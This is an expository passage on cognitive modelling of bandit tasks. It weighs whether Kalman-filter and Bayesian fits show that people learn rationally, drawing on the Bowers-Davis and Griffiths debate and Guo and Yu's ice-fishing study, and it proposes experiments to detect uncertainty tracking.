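Researchers can inspect every internal unit of a network, which they can't do with a person. Tuzsus and colleagues found that the small networks' internal estimate of how well things were going correlated at 0.97 with the last reward, and that the networks tended to switch machines when it was low. This resembles win-stay, lose-shift combined with a strong habit of staying. When a network switched, the researchers could predict its choice from the units' activity 70 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. Much of what the softmax rule treats as randomness in these networks therefore had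 an identifiable source.

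## What a good fit says about human rationality

The Kalman filter gives the correct beliefs about slot machines whose payoffs scatter and drift in a known way. It also describes people's choices well, often better than the delta rule. Together, these facts might suggest that people learn rationally. Psychologists have drawn similar conclusions about cognition more broadly. Bowers and Davis (2012) quote several in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, including the claim that in core domains human cognition "approaches an optimal level of performance".

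### Rational about the wrong machines

A player can apply Bayes' rule correctly to false assumptions about the machines. The players in the 2006 fit seemed to think the machines change wildly, and so to rely almost entirely on the last payoff. Someone who reasons this way follows the rule as strictly as someone who knows the true settings.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) defend Bayesian models against Bowers and Davis in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, but accept that behavior can be optimal only for a stated problem, which includes the learner's assumptions. On this view, "people learn rationally" means that they learn as they should given certain assumptions about the machines.

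If a player keeps choosing the same machine, an analyst can always find an assumption about how its mean payoff changes that would justify the player's learning rate, because every learning rate between 0 and 1 is the steady-state gain of some Kalman filter. The next table gives the typical step in the mean that the player would have to expect for different learning rates, if payoffs scatter by 4 points and the means follow a plain random walk.

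| Learning rate | Expected step, in points |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 11.4 |
| 0.99 | 39.6 |

A player who impatiently gives the latest payoff 90 per cent of the weight has the same estimates as a perfect Bayesian who expects an option's value to change in steps of 11 points. If the analyst infers the player's assumptions from the same choices the model has to explain, we learn very little by calling the player rational relative to those assumptions.

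The claim that people are rational is stronger if the model's assumptions come from a source other than the behavior it is meant to explain. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study of everyday predictions in which Griffiths and Tenenbaum first collected data on how the predicted quantities vary in the world, then derived the model's predictions from those data.

### Priors and tastes that fit afterwards

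In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Jones and Love complain that researchers seldom base a model's assumptions about the environment on measurement. Bowers and Davis give an example from vision. Objects seem to move more slowly at low contrast, and a Bayesian model explained this as a result of people expecting things to move slowly. Later experiments found that fast objects can seem faster at low contrast. Two modelers replied that a different prior, in which probability rises again at high speeds, could fit that result too.

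Modellers can adjust their assumptions about what a person wants as freely as those about what the person expects. Bowers and Davis also discuss a study of football goalkeepers, who save more penalty kicks if they wait to see where the ball goes but nearly always jump early. The study's researchers called jumping early optimal because a goalkeeper may feel worse about conceding a goal after standing still. If goalkeepers had waited, the researchers could have used the same theory to call that optimal too, by assuming the goalkeepers wanted something different. The exploration bonus, φ, gives bandit models this kind of freedom, because its sign can fit people who seek out neglected machines or people who avoid them.

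The filter can still be refuted. Its settings can produce almost any speed of learning, but they can't make an unusually surprising payoff speed up learning from the next one, or make a player learn less from a drifting machine after a longer absence. Surprise does speed up learning in some experiments, so the filter with fixed variances has already failed as a general theory.

Griffiths and colleagues would not count that failure against the Bayesian approach as a whole. They argue that experiments can refute a model, but a framework for building models survives as long as it keeps producing useful ones. A framework can also survive because researchers keep patching its models to fit new results, but the models that learn drift and noise correctly predicted that these would have opposite effects on Fang and Piray's players, who could easily have behaved otherwise.

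In their reply, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) say they never claimed that Bayesian models have more freedom than others, only that people wrongly suppose they have less. They add that the optimal solution to a problem and a merely adequate one will usually look much alike. Bandit research supports this. In the four-machine task, relying on the last payoff reduces earnings only slightly, and other reasonable learners might match the average player as closely as the filter does.

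### A false belief that costs almost nothing

Good earnings don't prove that a person's beliefs are correct either. In *Why so gloomy?*, Guo and Yu (2018) had 107 students play a computer game about ice fishing. Each game offered four fishing holes and 15 attempts, and each hole had a fixed chance of yielding a fish. The students played 50 games on each of four lakes. The average chance was 67 per cent on two of the lakes and 33 per cent on the other two. Before starting on a lake, students read whether fish were abundant there and how much the holes varied, and saw the catches from 20 other places on it.

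After each game, 32 of the students estimated the chances for the holes they had never tried. Their estimates were too low on three of the four lakes and did not differ significantly between lakes. They knew which lakes were rich but seemed to expect little from an untried hole on any lake.

Guo and Yu fitted three learning models to the choices, all with a version of softmax. The dynamic belief model, in which a hole's chance of yielding a fish can suddenly reset, gave people's choices a typical probability of 0.418. The delta rule gave 0.404, and a Bayesian model with fixed chances gave 0.386. Random guessing would give 0.25. According to the best-fitting model, players acted as if the chances reset every three or four trials, although the chances never changed during a game.

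Forgetting is a less likely explanation here than in most bandit tasks, because the screen showed every earlier success and failure at each hole. A habit of leaving a hole after a failure could still look like a belief that the chances of success change, and none of the three models included such a habit.

In the best model, the estimated expectations for untried holes were also low and similar on all four lakes, which matched what the students reported. In the model with fixed chances, these estimates instead rose and fell with the true averages, with a correlation of 0.96 across the lakes. The generous assumption that players knew the holes never changed would therefore have made them look rational in another way, as if they had also learned what each lake was like.

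The students nevertheless earned only slightly less than a player with correct beliefs and perfect planning. To find out why, Guo and Yu simulated players with different expectations on the two lakes where holes varied most. The perfect planner earned most when it expected the true average. A player who knew the chances were fixed but chose by softmax earned most when its expectation was well below the true average, and a softmax player who believed they changed earned most when its expectation was even lower. When each had its best expectation, the two softmax players earned nearly the same.

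An example shows how pessimism can help. Suppose a player on a rich lake has caught 8 fish in 10 attempts at one hole and has not tried the other three. Guo and Yu's version of softmax raises each hole's estimate to a power and makes the probability of choosing that hole proportional to the result. The next table uses a power of 12, which is about what they found for the model with fixed chances on the rich lake with varied holes. It also gives the initial expectation as much weight as six attempts.

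| Expected chance at an untried hole | Estimate for the tried hole | Probability of staying there | True chance of a fish on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (correct) | 75% | 58% | 71% |
| 40% | 65% | 99% | 75% |

The pessimist is wrong about all four holes but wastes fewer attempts. Pessimism is more useful when the learner believes the holes can change, because every estimate then keeps moving back towards the initial expectation, so a good hole loses part of its lead over the untried ones.

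Guo and Yu suggest that the brain may underestimate rewards to compensate for a false belief in change and a crude choice rule. The simulations show that pessimism would help such a player, but they don't show that people are pessimistic for this reason. Choosing less randomly would also help. In the example, doubling the power to 24 raises the correct player's probability of staying to 85 per cent.

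People were also less pessimistic than would have been most profitable, which Guo and Yu interpret as a possible compromise between earning more and representing the lake accurately. This account is hard to test because it allows for any amount of compensation. It would gain support if the players who believed most strongly in change also reported the lowest expectations.

### Habits from outside the laboratory

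People may expect change because the world outside the laboratory changes, as when a restaurant gets a new cook. Guo and Yu make this argument and note that a run of wins and losses gives only weak evidence about whether the chances have changed. A person who has spent a lifetime among changing options might reasonably need more than a few hundred short games to stop expecting change, especially if the expectation does so little harm.

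This is plausible, but Jones and Love's complaint applies, because nobody in this debate has measured how quickly rewards change in daily life and compared that with the rate bandit players seem to assume. If players bring the assumption from daily life, the same person should also expect similar rates of change in different games. Their expectations could still shift somewhat, since people learn faster when an experimenter makes rewards change more. But a lifelong habit would not explain why someone's assumed rate varied widely between games with the same true rate, if that were found.

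### From beliefs to choices

A player can hold correct beliefs and still choose badly. On the last trial of a game, the player should pick the machine with the highest belief mean, but a softmax player sometimes picks another. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, object more generally to treating "probabilistic" as if it meant "rational" or "optimal".

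Sometimes an apparent error in choosing comes from people's beliefs. In their later paper on forced choices, Guo and Yu recall a 2014 experiment by Yu and Huang in which people saw the outcomes of all the options. On average, people seemed to choose each option about as often as it was the right answer, a pattern called probability matching. Always choosing the most likely option would have been right more often. But according to a model in which people expected change, and so let chance runs sway their beliefs, they mostly chose the option that looked best to them on each trial.

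Random choices may also save effort. No one can work out the best plan for a restless bandit, and Griffiths and colleagues describe a proposal by Vul and colleagues that people often decide using a single sample from their beliefs. This is reasonable if more samples wouldn't improve the decision enough to justify the effort. In a bandit task, taking one sample per machine and choosing the highest is Thompson sampling, so the same behavior could be a way to explore or to save effort.

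The two explanations make different predictions. In the earlier example, one machine has a belief mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 3, and the other has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 9. A player who draws one value for each machine chooses the first 70 per cent of the time. Averaging four draws for each raises this to 85 per cent, and averaging sixteen raises it to 98 per cent. If players draw few values to save effort, higher stakes should lead them to draw more and choose more consistently, even on the last trial. Randomness that serves exploration should disappear on the last trial whatever the stakes. Without a test of this kind, the effort that thinking is assumed to take is one more quantity that an analyst can adjust until the behavior looks rational.

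### Acting as if

A player can behave much like a Kalman filter without calculating variances, for example by learning more from a machine they have not tried for a while.

Griffiths and colleagues do not see this as an objection. They compare a Bayesian model to the theory of aerodynamics, which helps explain why a bird's wing works but does not describe its muscles and bones. When people's behavior matches the optimal solution, the match suggests why they behave as they do and gives researchers a reason to look for simple methods that approximate that solution. For example, someone who recalls past events similar to the present one can approximate Bayesian inference without representing any probabilities.

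Bowers and Davis doubt that the optimal solution helps much in this search, since researchers already build and test simple methods without it. They also suspect that Bayesian models would have caused far less excitement if everyone had understood them as benchmarks rather than descriptions of what the mind computes. The two sides even disagree about what Bayesian researchers believe. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues reply that nobody holds the extreme view Jones and Love attack, and that Bayesian researchers care a great deal about mental processes. Bowers and Davis answer Griffiths and colleagues with quotations that seem to describe Bayesian processes in the mind.

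*Bayesian models of cognition revisited* (Tauber, Navarro and colleagues, 2017) proposes setting optimality aside and letting data drive psychological theory. On this descriptive reading, a high fitted diffusion variance shows that the player learns as if the machines' payoffs change quickly, but not whether that is sensible. This suits most uses of the Kalman filter in bandit research, where analysts want to compare people or find signals in the brain.

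When the model is read only as a description, without a claim that the behavior suits some problem, it no longer explains why people learn this way. The description also still depends on the rest of the model. In the fishing study, the model with fixed chances gave a neat description of what players expected on each lake, but the players' own reports contradicted it.

### How to recognise a learner who tracks uncertainty

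Players' reports of how sure they are could reveal more than their choices do. In the two-machine study with jumping means, people's confidence loosely matched a Bayesian learner's. But someone who remembers only how often or how recently they tried each machine would also feel more confident about some machines than others.

An experimenter can choose machines for which these rules disagree. The next table shows which machine each kind of player should feel less certain about, assuming that players have learned or been told how noisy and how changeable each machine is.

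| Difference between two machines, other things equal | Tracks variance | Counts visits | Remembers the last visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One has noisier payoffs | The noisier one | No difference | No difference |
| One drifts faster | The faster one | No difference | No difference |
| One has had fewer visits, and neither drifts | The one with fewer visits | The one with fewer visits | No difference |
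| One has gone unplayed for longer, and both drift | The neglected one | No difference | The neglected one |

The predicted differences in uncertainty can be large. Suppose the payoffs on two machines vary around their means with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the means drift from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 2.8 points on one machine and 5.6 on the other. Ten trials after the player last used each machine, the standard deviations of the player's beliefs about the means are about 9 and 18 points. Someone who goes only by the time since they last used each machine would be equally unsure of both.

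If a player learns as the filter does, stated confidence should also predict how far the next payoff moves the estimate, because both depend on the same belief variance. Suppose a player says before a payoff that a machine's mean is 50, with a 95 per cent range of plus or minus 8 points. The belief standard deviation is then about 4 points, and if payoffs also have a standard deviation of 4 points, the next one should move the estimate by half the prediction error. If the range had been plus or minus 16, the estimate should move by four-fifths of the error. The experimenter can check this by asking for the estimate again after the payoff, without fitting a model to any choices. If learning speeds up after an absence but stated confidence does not predict by how much, the player probably uses a rule based on elapsed time. Unreliable confidence reports would also weaken the relationship, so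 the experimenter should ask some questions twice to measure how consistent the answers are.

Eye movements offer a check that does not depend on what people can put into words. A player who tracks uncertainty and finds it attractive should look more at the machine with the higher belief variance, even on trials when they choose the other one. But people also look at what they like and at what they are about to choose, so the two machines would need to have equal belief means and to have been played equally often at similar times. If one machine's payoffs were noisier, the jumps themselves could draw extra looks. A machine that drifts faster while nobody plays it avoids this problem, because its uncertainty grows without the player seeing any new payoffs.
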